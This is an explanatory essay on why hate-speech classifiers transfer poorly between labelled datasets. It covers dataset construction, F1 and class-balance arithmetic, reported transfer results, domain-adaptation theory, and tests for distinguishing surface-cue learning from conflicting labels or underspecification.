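# What cross-dataset failure implies about the moral concepts classifiers learn

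## How hate-speech classifiers are tested on other datasets, and how they fail

Hate speech attacks a person or a group, or promotes hatred of them, because of some aspect of identity such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) uses roughly this definition and separates hate speech from offensive language more broadly, which may be rude or profane without having anything to do with who the target is. A hate-speech classifier is a program that labels a post as hateful or not hateful, usually by first estimating a probability. Online platforms want classifiers because keyword filters cannot handle nuance and human moderators cannot read everything in time.

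Nearly all of these classifiers are trained by supervised learning. People label thousands of posts, and researchers adjust a statistical model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, then test it on held-back posts from the same dataset. Scores on these posts are often high. From 2018 onwards, several groups tried a harder check, the cross-dataset test, in which they trained a classifier on one labelled dataset and scored it on another. Transfer, meaning how well performance carries over from the training dataset to a different one, was often poor.

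That result matters to anyone who hopes a machine can learn a moral concept from labelled examples. How much it matters depends partly on how people make the datasets and calculate the scores.

### Making a dataset

Hateful posts are rare on social media, so a team that labelled a random sample would spend most of its money on harmless ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets* (Jaf and Barakat, 2024) describes a common alternative, which is to search for topics likely to attract hate. Waseem and Hovy, who made one of the earliest datasets, searched Twitter for topics such as "Islam terror" and labelled the results. This raises the share of hateful posts but also ties the dataset to those topics. Other teams collect posts from sites where hate is common, such as the white supremacist forum Stormfront or the social network Gab. A few have people or language models write the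 posts.

The team also needs a definition of hate speech and instructions that tell annotators how to apply it. The annotators may be experts or crowdworkers, who are members of the public paid to do small tasks online. Often several people read each post and the majority decides its label. The definition, the instructions and the annotators together make up the labelling scheme, which varies from team to team.

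Datasets use different sets of labels, so before a cross-dataset test researchers usually reduce each set to two classes, hate and not hate, but they do not all do this the same way. The Davidson dataset, for instance, sorts tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, removed the offensive tweets before testing. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, counted an offensive tweet as hateful if at least one annotator had called it hate, and such tweets make up 69.8% of their hateful class. With another dataset, HateXplain, both teams dropped the posts that annotators had judged offensive, whereas *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counts them as hateful and warns readers to bear this in mind when comparing datasets. Two papers that report scores on HateXplain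 may therefore have tested their classifiers on different tasks.

### Training and scoring a classifier

For most of the period since 2019, the standard starting point has been BERT, a language model already trained on a very large body of English text. Fine-tuning means continuing that training on the labelled posts. Jaf and Barakat's procedure is typical. They clean the text, replacing usernames and links with placeholders, and cut or pad each post to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). BERT, which has 110 million adjustable parameters, turns the tokens into lists of numbers, and a single extra layer turns those into a probability that the post is hateful. A loss function measures how far the probability is from the human label, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce that gap. They use 80% of each dataset for training, setting aside a tenth of that to monitor progress, and keep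 the remaining 20% for the test.

Training is partly random because the added layer starts with random values and the model processes the examples in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes both. Two runs with different seeds produce slightly different classifiers, so careful researchers average the results over several seeds.

The usual score is macro-F1. Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, and the classifier flags 90 posts, of which 60 really are hateful. Its precision on the hateful class, the share of flagged posts that deserved it, is 60/90 = 0.667. Its recall, the share of hateful posts that it caught, is 60/100 = 0.600. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

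F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.632

The classifier leaves 910 posts unflagged, 870 of which are harmless. For the harmless class, precision is therefore 870/910 = 0.956, recall is 870/900 = 0.967, and F1 is 0.961. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, (0.632 + 0.961)/2 = 0.796.

Accuracy would have made the classifier look better, since the classifier got 930 of 1,000 posts right. But a program that never flags anything gets 900 right on the same test, and its macro-F1 is only 0.474. Suppose the first classifier is then tested on a second dataset of the same size and proportions, where it flags 50 posts, 20 of them correctly. Its accuracy falls only from 93% to 89%, but its F1 on the hateful class falls to 0.267 and its macro-F1 to 0.604. Researchers commonly multiply F1 by 100 and speak of points, so this classifier has lost 19 points of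 macro-F1 in transfer.

Some papers also report weighted F1 or AUC. Weighted F1 averages the classes' F1 scores in proportion to class size, so it is close to macro-F1 when the classes are equally large and tends to overstate performance when they are not. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging posts.

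### The main datasets and HateCheck

Much of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets. The entries below for the three oldest are based on Yin and Zubiaga. The entries for Dynamically Generated Hate and ToxiGen are based on *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Where the posts come from | Labels for harmful posts | Who labelled them |
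|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016), also cited as Talat and Hovy | Twitter | racism, sexism | experts |
| Davidson (2017) | Twitter | hate speech, offensive | crowdworkers |
| Founta (2018) | Twitter | hate speech, offensive | crowdworkers |
| HateXplain (2021) | Twitter and Gab | hate speech, offensive | three annotators per post, who also gave rationales |
| Dynamically Generated Hate (2021) | annotators, who wrote posts to fool a classifier | hate, with its type and target | the annotators |
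| ToxiGen (2022) | a language model, writing about 13 minority groups | toxic | human annotators, on a subset |

For Dynamically Generated Hate, annotators wrote posts and tested them on a classifier built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They added the posts it misclassified to the training set, then tried to write posts that the improved classifier would also get wrong. Often they changed an existing post just enough to reverse its correct label. The dataset has about 41,000 entries, a little over half of them hateful, and many are deliberately hard to classify.

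HateCheck (Röttger and colleagues, 2021) is a diagnostic suite, not a sample of real posts. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of carefully constructed examples that test particular abilities, such as handling negation, recognising counter-speech (posts that answer or condemn hate), or giving the same verdict when one protected group replaces another. A classifier that flags every sentence containing a certain slur could score well on an ordinary test set, because most sentences with the slur are hateful. HateCheck would expose this flaw because it scores each kind of case separately. Researchers use it only for testing.

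### The record up to 2021

Early neural networks performed badly on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. In 2018 Gröndahl and colleagues trained several models on four datasets and tested each model on the other datasets. According to Yin and Zubiaga, two then-popular networks each lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 when they were moved between Twitter hate-speech datasets. They also note that the study did not hold the type of model constant across conditions, which makes its figure approximate. But simpler methods, which count short strings of characters or average word vectors, showed the same pattern in other studies.

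Arango and colleagues got a similar figure in 2020. They took two models that had been considered state of the art on Waseem and Hovy's data and tested them on HatEval, a 2019 dataset of tweets about women and immigrants. Both lost around 30 points. They also found that two errors had inflated the original scores. One was extracting features from the training and test posts together, which leaked information about the test posts into the model. The other was duplicating posts from the smaller class to balance the classes before splitting the data, so a model could be tested on copies of posts it had been trained on. Gröndahl and colleagues had separately failed to reproduce one of the published results. Part of the 30-point drop for these two models therefore came from inflated original scores, but their scores on HatEval were still poor.

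Fine-tuned BERT did somewhat better. Swamy and colleagues tested it in 2019 across four datasets (Waseem and Hovy, Davidson, Founta, and a collection of offensive tweets by Zampieri and colleagues) and found losses of 2 to 30 points. For some pairs of datasets, performance barely dropped. Classifiers trained on either Founta or Zampieri's collection worked well on the other, and both teams had used similar search terms to find tweets.

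Wiegand and colleagues had also found such a group, using FastText, a simple classifier built on word vectors. Models trained on Founta, a Wikipedia comment dataset from the competition site Kaggle, or an older collection of abusive messages scored above 70 on the other two. Scores were around 60 or lower when either the training or the test data came from outside the group.

It is less clear what makes a good training dataset. Swamy and colleagues thought a larger proportion of abusive posts helped. Wiegand and colleagues concluded that explicit abuse and less biased sampling mattered most, and their two best training datasets, Founta and the Kaggle data, had the smallest proportions of abusive posts. Caselli and colleagues trained BERT on their own dataset and got even better results on HatEval than a BERT trained on HatEval itself. Yin and Zubiaga found these studies too inconsistent to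 settle the question.

### Transfer from 2024 to 2026

A BERT-sized model fine-tuned on one dataset still transfers badly to others. Larger models and models trained on many datasets at once do better, and some of the larger ones do much better. Nobody has yet produced a classifier that performs consistently across datasets.

In the broadest recent test of the basic method, Jaf and Barakat trained BERT on each of ten public datasets, cut down so that hateful and harmless posts were equally common, and tested each classifier on the other nine. Weighted F1 ranged from 69.7 to 93.0 when classifiers were tested on the dataset they were trained on. Their averages on the other datasets ranged from 36.3 to 65.6, and random guessing would score about 50. The classifier trained on a large Twitter dataset that pairs text with images had the lowest score in both cases. Without it, the lowest average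 on other datasets was 53.1, still close to chance.

The classifier trained on Davidson scored 93.0 on its own dataset, the best such score of the ten, and averaged 58.3 on the others. It reached 75.3 on a set of YouTube and Facebook comments but only 43.5 on Waseem and Hovy. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy scored 61.8 on Davidson. An earlier study in Yin and Zubiaga's review had found that Davidson was the better of the two to train on. Which dataset transfers better to the other can change when studies use different models and different ways of reducing the labels to two classes.

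Shubeli and colleagues ran all six transfers among Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain in November 2026. BERT's AUC averaged 0.672, ranging from 0.612 to 0.704. Further training on its own confident predictions for the new dataset lowered the average slightly, to 0.647. Further training on 2,000 human-labelled posts from the new dataset raised it to 0.891, so BERT could do the task once it was trained on that dataset's labels. LLaMA-3-8B, a much larger model from Meta, scored 0.874 with no hate-speech training, only a prompt and two examples. The benchmarks are older than LLaMA-3 and may have been in its training data. The team could check this for a comparable open model, OLMo-7B, and found a third to three fifths of the test posts in its pretraining text. On ToxiGen, OLMo-7B still scored 0.870 after the team removed every match.

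A classifier's score can drop on a second dataset simply because that dataset is harder. A better comparison is with the score of the same model trained on the second dataset. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) reports both scores. BERT trained on general harmful language in Polish falls from 87.5 to 56.8 when tested on misogyny, a loss of 31 points. BERT trained on the misogyny data scores 75.3. About 12 of the 31 points therefore reflect a harder test, and the other 19 result from training on a different dataset.

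#### Larger models

The clearest improvement comes from Cheremetiev and colleagues' work on implicit hate, which relies on stereotype, sarcasm or coded language and contains no explicit slur. They fine-tuned embedding models, which turn a text into one list of numbers that captures its meaning, and compared them with earlier specialised systems. The training data was the Implicit Hate Corpus, a set of tweets from the accounts of American extremist groups. The macro-F1 scores below are for their largest model, NV-Embed (7 billion parameters), and for LAHN, the best of the earlier systems on the home dataset. The Social Bias Inference Corpus is a set of Reddit and Twitter posts that annotators rated for offensiveness.

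| Tested on | LAHN, trained on Implicit Hate Corpus | NV-Embed, trained on Implicit Hate Corpus | NV-Embed, trained on the test dataset's own posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus (home) | 80.6 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 64.0 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| Dynamically Generated Hate | 49.5 | 72.6 | 90.4 |
| ToxiGen | 64.5 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

The two models score almost the same when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but changing the model raises scores on other datasets by 13 to 23 points. Testing only on the training dataset would have missed this difference. NV-Embed comes within 2 points of the score it gets on ToxiGen when trained on ToxiGen's own data, but on Dynamically Generated Hate it falls almost 18 points short of the equivalent score.

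Among the embedding models, the larger ones transferred better, but size does not seem to be enough. Cheremetiev and colleagues ran the same procedure on Llama3-8B, a text-generation model slightly larger than NV-Embed. It scored 54.2 on Dynamically Generated Hate and 63.4 on ToxiGen, no better overall than the older systems. How much of the model they trained also mattered more on other datasets than on the one used for training. When they froze NV-Embed and trained only the small classifier on top of it, its score on the dataset it was trained on fell by just over a point, while its ToxiGen score fell from 84.8 to 76.6.

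#### Training on many datasets

Another approach is to train on many datasets. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) gathered 36 English datasets, about 650,000 examples, and rewrote them all as questions and answers without reducing the labels to two classes. They trained Qwen3-4B, a deliberately small open model, to answer the questions. To measure transfer, they repeated the training nine times, each time leaving out one dataset and testing on it. Across 17 tasks, the average score, mostly macro-F1, was 50.4 before this training, 56.4 after training without the test dataset, and 70.3 after training that included it.

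Training on 35 other datasets raises the average score by 6 points, and including the test dataset raises it by another 14. But these averages cover some unusual tasks, such as rewriting a toxic sentence politely or naming the subtype of a sexist remark, and several of these have no counterpart in the other datasets. Five of the tasks are basic yes-or-no questions about whether a post is hateful, offensive, sexist or misogynous. On those five, the average is 67.4 without this training, 73.2 with the 35 other datasets, and 78.2 with the test dataset included, so leaving out the test dataset lowers the score by only 5 points. This is much better than the BERT-era results, although it required training on 35 datasets.

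The HatEval results don't quite fit this pattern. The untrained model scored 58.1 on HatEval's basic task, training on the other datasets lowered that to 52.5, and adding HatEval's own training posts only raised it to 56.8. The problem seems to lie within HatEval, since Shubeli and colleagues point out that tweets with certain hashtags or terms are labeled hateful at different rates in its official training and test portions. When they made their own split of the training portion, one of their BERT classifiers, after adapting to HatEval posts, reached an AUC of 0.871 on it. The same procedure yielded 0.657 on the official test portion, so a transfer failure of this size can occur within a single dataset.

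#### Synthetic data

Zhang and colleagues first scored existing detectors on four benchmarks, using F1 on the hateful class rather than macro-F1. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, got 85.3 on HateBenchSet, a collection of posts written by language models, and 55.5 on Measuring Hate Speech, which draws on YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. A RoBERTa model trained on 13 English datasets got 90.8 on Davidson and 68.8 on Measuring Hate Speech. Large commercial models also scored much lower on some datasets than on others. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used with a prompt, got 87.5 on HateXplain and 48.0 on Measuring Hate Speech.

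To address this, the team generated training data. Eight language models wrote statements about 34 identity groups in the voices of many invented speakers. Six automatic judges then labelled the statements, and a statement counted as hateful if at least four judges agreed. From these the team drew a balanced set of 67,452 examples. DeBERTa-v3, a model not much bigger than BERT, was trained only on this set and averaged 77.5 over the four benchmarks, with scores ranging from 70.9 to 88.9. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 70.7 to 78.4.

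Adding synthetic data raised the four-benchmark average of a detector originally trained on Dynamically Generated Hate from 75.2 to 77.3, but the whole gain came from HateBenchSet. The detector's average on the three benchmarks that people wrote stayed at 73.8. HateBenchSet resembles the synthetic training data, since language models wrote both and both cover 34 groups under the same scheme. Llama-3.1-8B did improve on the human-written benchmarks, from 68.2 to 75.9. Synthetic data seems to help a general model with no training in the task much more than a detector that already has some.

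#### Fourteen languages

The largest transfer study of 2026, *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), tested transfer between languages. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B separately on each of 14 languages, using balanced training sets of about 9,000 posts where available, and tested every classifier on every language. Six classifiers scored between 90 and 96 on the language they were trained on. The English classifier scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German, while classifiers trained on those languages scored 94, 90 and 90. Scores for some distant language pairs fell below 50. The Bengali classifier scored 42 on German, and the Chinese classifier scored 38 on Arabic.

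Other pairs did well, such as Urdu to Hindi, which reached 85. The classifiers trained on Arabic and on Indonesian both did better on Persian than the one trained on Persian, which had only about 1,000 hateful training posts. Similarity between languages was the best predictor of transfer that the team measured, with a rank correlation of 0.46, followed by overlap in the years of collection at 0.35. Each language also had its own dataset and annotators, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of language. Two smaller models from another family produced the same clusters of languages.

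Pooling all 14 languages had a different effect from pooling English datasets. English, French and Spanish gained between 2 and 5 points over single-language training, while Persian and Malay lost 16. Training only on clusters of languages that already transferred well to one another worked better, and hardly any language lost points.

Bokaei and colleagues also read through examples to see which kinds of hate the classifiers recognised across languages. Explicit hate transferred fairly easily. A classifier trained on Persian detected a French post that combined a death wish with a racial insult, and one trained on Spanish detected crude insults against feminists in Chinese. The Spanish one missed a Chinese post that disparaged women through an allusion to a Tang dynasty emperor. This is an impression from selected examples, not a measurement. Results on HateCheck, which exists in several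 languages, show that explicit hate does not always transfer either. When Edman and colleagues tested their English-trained model on the non-English versions, it was nearly perfect on the harmless cases in every language but notably poor on slurs, which differ between languages. Overall, it did worse on the non-English versions than the same model had before the English training.

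## What a transfer failure can and cannot show

Poor transfer scores are often taken to show that the classifiers never learned what hate speech is. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) attributes the drop on new datasets to "reliance on domain-specific artifacts", such as fixating on particular slurs. Girón and colleagues also blame overfitting to the quirks of one dataset, but they count annotation conventions among those quirks, and these come from the people who labelled the posts.

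If a classifier trained on dataset A scores lower on dataset B, concluding that it learned no concept requires at least four more premises. The drop must come from more mistakes, not from how the score responds to a different mix of posts. The labels in B must mark the same thing as the labels in A. Someone with the concept must be able to judge the posts in B without knowing slang or political background that A never covered. And the classifier must have relied on something less than a concept, since a classifier that learned a clear but different concept would also fail.

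Several of these problems arise together in *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which tested publicly available models on 240,000 annotated tweets sampled at random from a single day in September 2022. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Only about 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful. The models also confused hate with rudeness. On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample were offensive rather than hateful. The targets of hate differed too. Political groups were the target of up to 66% of the hate in German, and the annotators counted "Greens are vermin" as hateful, which a definition limited to characteristics such as ethnicity and religion would exclude. We cannot tell from the fall from 87.2% to 9.4% how much each of these differences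 contributed.

### How class balance changes F1

F1 can fall with no change in the classifier at all. Let R be recall on the hateful posts, F the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags, and r the number of harmless posts for each hateful one. Then, rearranging a formula in *Steering LLMs?* (2026),

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + rF)

R and F describe how the classifier treats each kind of post, while r describes only the test set. As hateful posts become rarer, r grows and false alarms eventually far outnumber correct flags. The table below shows this for one hypothetical classifier, with R at 80% and F at 5%, on test sets that differ only in their share of hateful posts. *NaijaHate* (2024) gives the shares of 31% for English hate-speech datasets and 0.16% for Nigerian Twitter. The 0.7% share is the HateDay average.

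| Share of posts that are hateful | Precision | F1, hateful class | Macro-F1 | Average recall of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.941 | 0.865 | 0.874 | 0.875 |
| 31% | 0.878 | 0.837 | 0.884 | 0.875 |
| 10% | 0.640 | 0.711 | 0.837 | 0.875 |
| 0.7% | 0.101 | 0.180 | 0.577 | 0.875 |
| 0.16% | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.511 | 0.875 |

Macro-F1 also changes, because each class's F1 depends on precision and therefore on the class mix. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found that accuracy, macro precision, macro-F1 and weighted F1 can all change when only the class sizes do, while macro recall, the last column of the table, stays fixed. Another option is to recompute F1 with the same r for every test set, which *Steering LLMs?* calls calibrated F1.

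Class balance cannot explain most of the transfer failures, though. Jaf and Barakat balanced the classes in all ten of their datasets, and their classifiers still did badly on datasets they weren't trained on. Shubeli and colleagues chose AUC partly because it stays comparable when the share of hateful posts differs. Results on random samples of social media need more care. A random ordering of posts has an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts, which is about 0.7% on HateDay and about 31% on the English academic datasets. Even models that ranked posts equally well on both would have had a much lower average precision on HateDay.

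### A working test for having a concept

Even if the extra mistakes are real, whether they reveal a missing concept depends on what it takes to have one, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main views, on which concepts are mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects such as the meanings of words. On the ability view, having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. This view is the easiest to apply to a classifier because it doesn't require agreement about what counts as a representation inside a network. But a program that outputs a single probability draws no inferences about hate speech, so at best it has only part of the ability, which is telling hate speech from other text.

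In a working test for that half, the classifier's verdicts should stay the same when irrelevant features of a post change, and change when relevant ones do. If it flags a post demanding that one religious group be driven out of the country, it should also flag the same post when it names a different religious group or contains a spelling mistake. It should not flag a post that quotes the demand in order to condemn it. Both parts of the test are necessary, because a program that never flags anything would pass the first perfectly, and one that changes its verdict after any edit would do well on the second.

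*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method for testing language software that includes both kinds of test. An invariance test changes the text in a way that should not affect the output. In a directional expectation test, the tester predicts beforehand which way a change should move the output. Neither test needs a human label for the altered text, since the tester only compares the outputs for the original and altered versions.

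One model they tested was a BERT model trained to judge whether two Quora questions were duplicates. It agreed with the human labels on 91.1% of pairs. When they replaced a person's name with the same new name in both questions, the verdict should not have changed, but it did in 11.8% of cases. When they changed the name in only one question, so that the two were about different people, BERT still called them duplicates in 35.1% of cases. So a model can score above 90% on its own task without reliably recognizing what makes two questions the same. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar pair of conditions to a model's internal activations, looking for features that stay the same under paraphrase but differ when the meaning differs.

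With hate speech, the difficulty is deciding which features are relevant, and this depends on the labelling scheme. If scheme A's protected characteristics are only ethnicity and religion, while scheme B's also include political affiliation, then swapping "Muslims" for "Greens" is a relevant change under A and an irrelevant one under B. A classifier could therefore pass the test under A and fail it under B even though its concept stayed the same. Conversely, a classifier that had learned only surface cues could transfer well between Founta's dataset and Zampieri's, which may share those cues because they were collected with similar search terms.

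### A bound on target error

Learning theory offers a way to sort the possible causes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on a new dataset (the target), given how well it does on the kind of data it learned from (the source):

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Error here means the share of posts on which the classifier and the labels disagree, not an F1 score. The bound holds for every classifier in a fixed class H, such as the set of all classifiers that fine-tuning BERT could produce.

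The divergence measures how different the two sets of posts are, ignoring their labels. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other at some rate on source posts and at some rate on target posts. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair in H. Half the divergence therefore ranges from 0, when every pair disagrees equally often on both sets, to 1, when some pair agrees on every post in one set and on none in the other.

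The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error (source error plus target error) that any single classifier in H can reach. The classifier that reaches it, h*, is only a reference point in the proof, so nobody has to find it.

The bound comes from adding three inequalities. A classifier's target error is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on target posts. By the definition of divergence, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source posts by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on source posts is at most the sum of their source errors, because wherever they differ one of them must be wrong. If the source error is 8%, half the divergence is 20% and λ is 10%, the target error is at most 38% and may be much lower. When researchers estimate the divergence from samples, the bound gains another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

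Researchers can estimate the divergence without target labels by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. The better it does, the larger the divergence. In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues tried a version of this on Amazon product reviews, with clothing as the target. On a scale from 0 to 1, their estimated distance from clothing was 0.336 for kitchen appliances, 0.447 for electronics, 0.715 for DVDs and 0.78 for books. Training on reviews of the more distant products led to more errors on clothing. They left λ out of their estimate because they expected it to be small. That was reasonable for reviews, where "positive" meant four or five stars whatever the product. Hate speech has no equivalent rating, and much of the dispute is about whether λ is small.

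Conflicting labels raise λ, because when two schemes label the same post differently, any classifier must be wrong by one scheme or the other. In the extreme case, where two datasets hold the same posts with opposite labels, any classifier's errors on the two add up to 100%. Blitzer and colleagues point out that the source labels in such a case would still carry plenty of information about the target, but a classifier trained on them would fail. A large λ does not prove conflict, however, because H may be too limited to fit both datasets.

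The no-concept explanation corresponds to the divergence term in the bound. A rule that flags a certain slur and a rule that flags attacks on a group may nearly always agree on posts that a team found by searching for the slur, but disagree more often elsewhere. The underspecification explanation depends on the same term. If two training runs produce classifiers with a source error of 5% each, the classifiers can disagree on at most 10% of source posts, but if half the divergence is 30%, they may disagree on as many as 40% of target posts. The two explanations differ on whether training reliably picks the slur rule or could as easily have picked the rule about attacks. The bound has no term for that, since it covers every classifier in H. Source error doesn't help decide between them either, because in the cases at issue the classifier did well on its own dataset.

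### Why conflict must be measured on shared posts

In practice, λ can also be close to zero when two annotation schemes conflict. Suppose dataset A consists of long forum posts and dataset B of short tweets, and B's annotators mark certain insults against women as hateful while A's annotators do not. A flexible classifier can match both sets of labels, and so keep λ low, by applying A's standard to long posts and B's to short ones.

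*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the problem with an example. Twelve points lie in a row, alternating between target and source and starting with a target point. The target points are labelled 1 and the source points 0. Suppose H contains only threshold rules, which give 1 to everything left of some cut-off and 0 to everything else. The best of these has a combined error of 5/6, so λ is 5/6, while half the divergence is only 1/6. If H instead contains every possible rule, one of them labels all twelve points correctly, so λ drops to 0. But some rules can now also separate the two sets perfectly, so half the divergence rises to 1. In both cases a classifier with no source error has a bound of 1. The points and their labels are the same, but λ makes up most of the bound in the first case and the divergence makes up all of it in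 the second. Fine-tuned language models are flexible enough to be much nearer the second case than the first.

The same paper notes that two realistic samples will seldom contain the same point twice, and when no point repeats, any labels are consistent with a single shared rule. It also proves that a low λ, even combined with a shared labelling rule, does not guarantee success. The proof constructs two possible targets with opposite correct labels. The learner is given labelled source posts and unlabelled target posts, and cannot use them to tell the two targets apart. Whatever classifier it produces, the error rates on the two targets add up to 100%, so it gets at least half the posts wrong on one of them. This is a pure case of underspecification, because the labels do not conflict but the training data do not determine how to label the target posts.

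Chen and Xia (2026) meet the same obstacle in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Measuring how far two labelling rules differ requires comparing the labels they would give the same item. Where a dataset has no items, its rule could assign any label, so the difference is undefined and more data of the same kind won't help. They propose pairing items in one dataset with nearby items in the other and comparing their labels. This seems risky for hate speech, because posts with similar wording often deserve different labels. For instance, Tonneau and colleagues found that some false alarms were harmless tweets that would have been hateful with a few letters changed.

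*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a fall in performance into one part due to changed labelling on the kinds of input that both datasets contain, and two parts due to the inputs they do not share. For hate speech, the cleanest overlap is a set of posts that people have labelled under both datasets' labelling schemes.

### How much label disagreement can explain

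With such a set, simple arithmetic limits how much of a failure the labels can explain. Suppose two schemes agree on 80% of the shared posts, and a classifier matches scheme A on 90%. Assume also that its errors are equally common on disputed and undisputed posts. Out of 1,000 posts, it matches A on 900, and the schemes agree on 720 of those, so there it matches B as well. It misses A on the other 100. The schemes disagree on 20 of these, and because there are only two labels, missing A on those posts means matching B. The expected match with scheme B is therefore

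0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

or, for a classifier that matches A at rate p and schemes that agree at rate a, pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). A flawless follower of scheme A would reach only 80%. A score of 74% against B's labels is thus no evidence of poor learning. If the classifier matches B's labels on only 60% of B's own posts, 14 points need another explanation.

The assumption about errors is doubtful, since disputed posts are often borderline and a classifier may well make more errors on them. If all 100 errors fell on disputed posts, the match with B would be 90%, and if none did, it would be 70%. A score of 60% is below that range, so the distribution of errors leaves at least 10 points unexplained. Either the classifier follows scheme A less well on B's posts than on the shared ones, or the schemes disagree more often on B's posts.

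Raw agreement can also be misleading when hate is rare. If two schemes each mark 5% of posts as hateful and never mark the same post, they still agree on 90% of posts. Researchers should therefore also report agreement among the posts that at least one scheme marks as hateful.

Disagreement rates are hard to interpret when the datasets don't share posts. Shubeli and colleagues found that LLaMA-3's confident labels differed from the human labels on 7.3% of posts in Davidson, 24.2% in HatEval and 35.2% in HateXplain. In HateXplain, 99% of the disagreements were posts that LLaMA-3 labelled hateful and the annotators did not. This could be because LLaMA-3 was applying a broader definition of hate speech than the annotators, or because it tends to flag any post containing a slur.

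### What each explanation predicts

Five tests can help to tell the three explanations apart, some more decisively than others. Adding a few labels from the target dataset should improve the target score under any of the explanations (200 labels raised the average AUC of Shubeli and colleagues' BERT by 0.093), so researchers also need to check performance on the original dataset and on a third one.

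Stating a dataset's definition in the prompt works only with models that follow written instructions, and it needs a control. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) compares prompts containing the dataset's own definition with prompts containing another dataset's. If the other dataset's definition helps just as much, the improvement does not come from the definition's content.

Retraining with new random seeds can reveal underspecification but cannot rule it out, because training may produce the same rule every time even when several rules are equally good. More than one explanation can also be true, each for some of the posts, and the results will then be mixed. Each prediction below assumes that a single explanation accounts for the whole failure to transfer from dataset A to dataset B.

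| Test | No-concept explanation | Conflicting-labels explanation | Underspecification explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel the same posts under the other scheme | The two sets of labels mostly agree, and the classifier does badly on B's posts by either | The labels often differ, and the classifier does well on B's posts once they have labels from A's scheme | The two sets of labels mostly agree, and how badly the classifier does on B's posts depends on the training run |
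| Remove the hateful content but keep the form | The post often stays flagged | The flag goes, if the content was hateful under A's scheme | The flag goes in some training runs and stays in others that score equally well on A |
| Retrain with new seeds | Scores on B are low every time, with much the same errors | Scores on B are low every time, with errors mainly on posts that the schemes dispute | Scores on A hardly change, while scores or verdicts on B vary widely |
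| Add a few labels from B | Scores on B rise as the classifier picks up B's cues, with little gain on a third dataset | Scores on B rise, and scores on A fall where the schemes conflict | Scores on B rise quickly if the new labels separate the rival concepts, with little loss on A |
| State the definition | Little change, because the model cannot connect the definition with the posts | B's definition improves agreement with B's labels, and A's definition does not | A precise definition narrows the differences between runs and improves scores if it matches the labels |

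## The explanation that classifiers learn surface cues

The no-concept explanation starts with how people build datasets. A team that searches for keywords gets posts on a few topics, and on some of those topics nearly all the posts it collects may be hateful. If a handful of people wrote most of the hateful posts, their vocabulary and style will also correlate with the hateful label. Topic, vocabulary and style then become surface cues, features that predict the label in one dataset without being what makes a post hateful.

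Classifiers learn these cues because the loss function depends only on the classifier's output and the human label, not on the annotator's reasons for choosing that label. Suppose many of the sexist tweets in a dataset mention football. Each one increases the weight the classifier gives to the word "football", and only harmless tweets about football would lower it. If the dataset contains few of those, the weight stays high. Testing on held-out posts doesn't reveal the problem because they came from the same search. The errors appear on other datasets, where most posts that mention football are harmless.

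### Topics and authors in Waseem and Hovy's data

Football is a surface cue in Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset, which contains many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, a large share of them sexist. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) trained FastText on six datasets and found that it generally scored lower where fewer of the abusive posts contained an openly abusive word. But it did suspiciously well on Waseem and Hovy's data, with a macro-F1 of 80.5 even though only 44% of the abusive posts contained such a word. On a dataset where the share was 51%, macro-F1 was 71.8.

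They then ranked the words in each dataset by how strongly each was associated with abuse. In Founta's data, which is closer to a random sample of Twitter, the top ten were almost all insults and obscenities. In Waseem and Hovy's, the top ten included "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "sport" and "driver".

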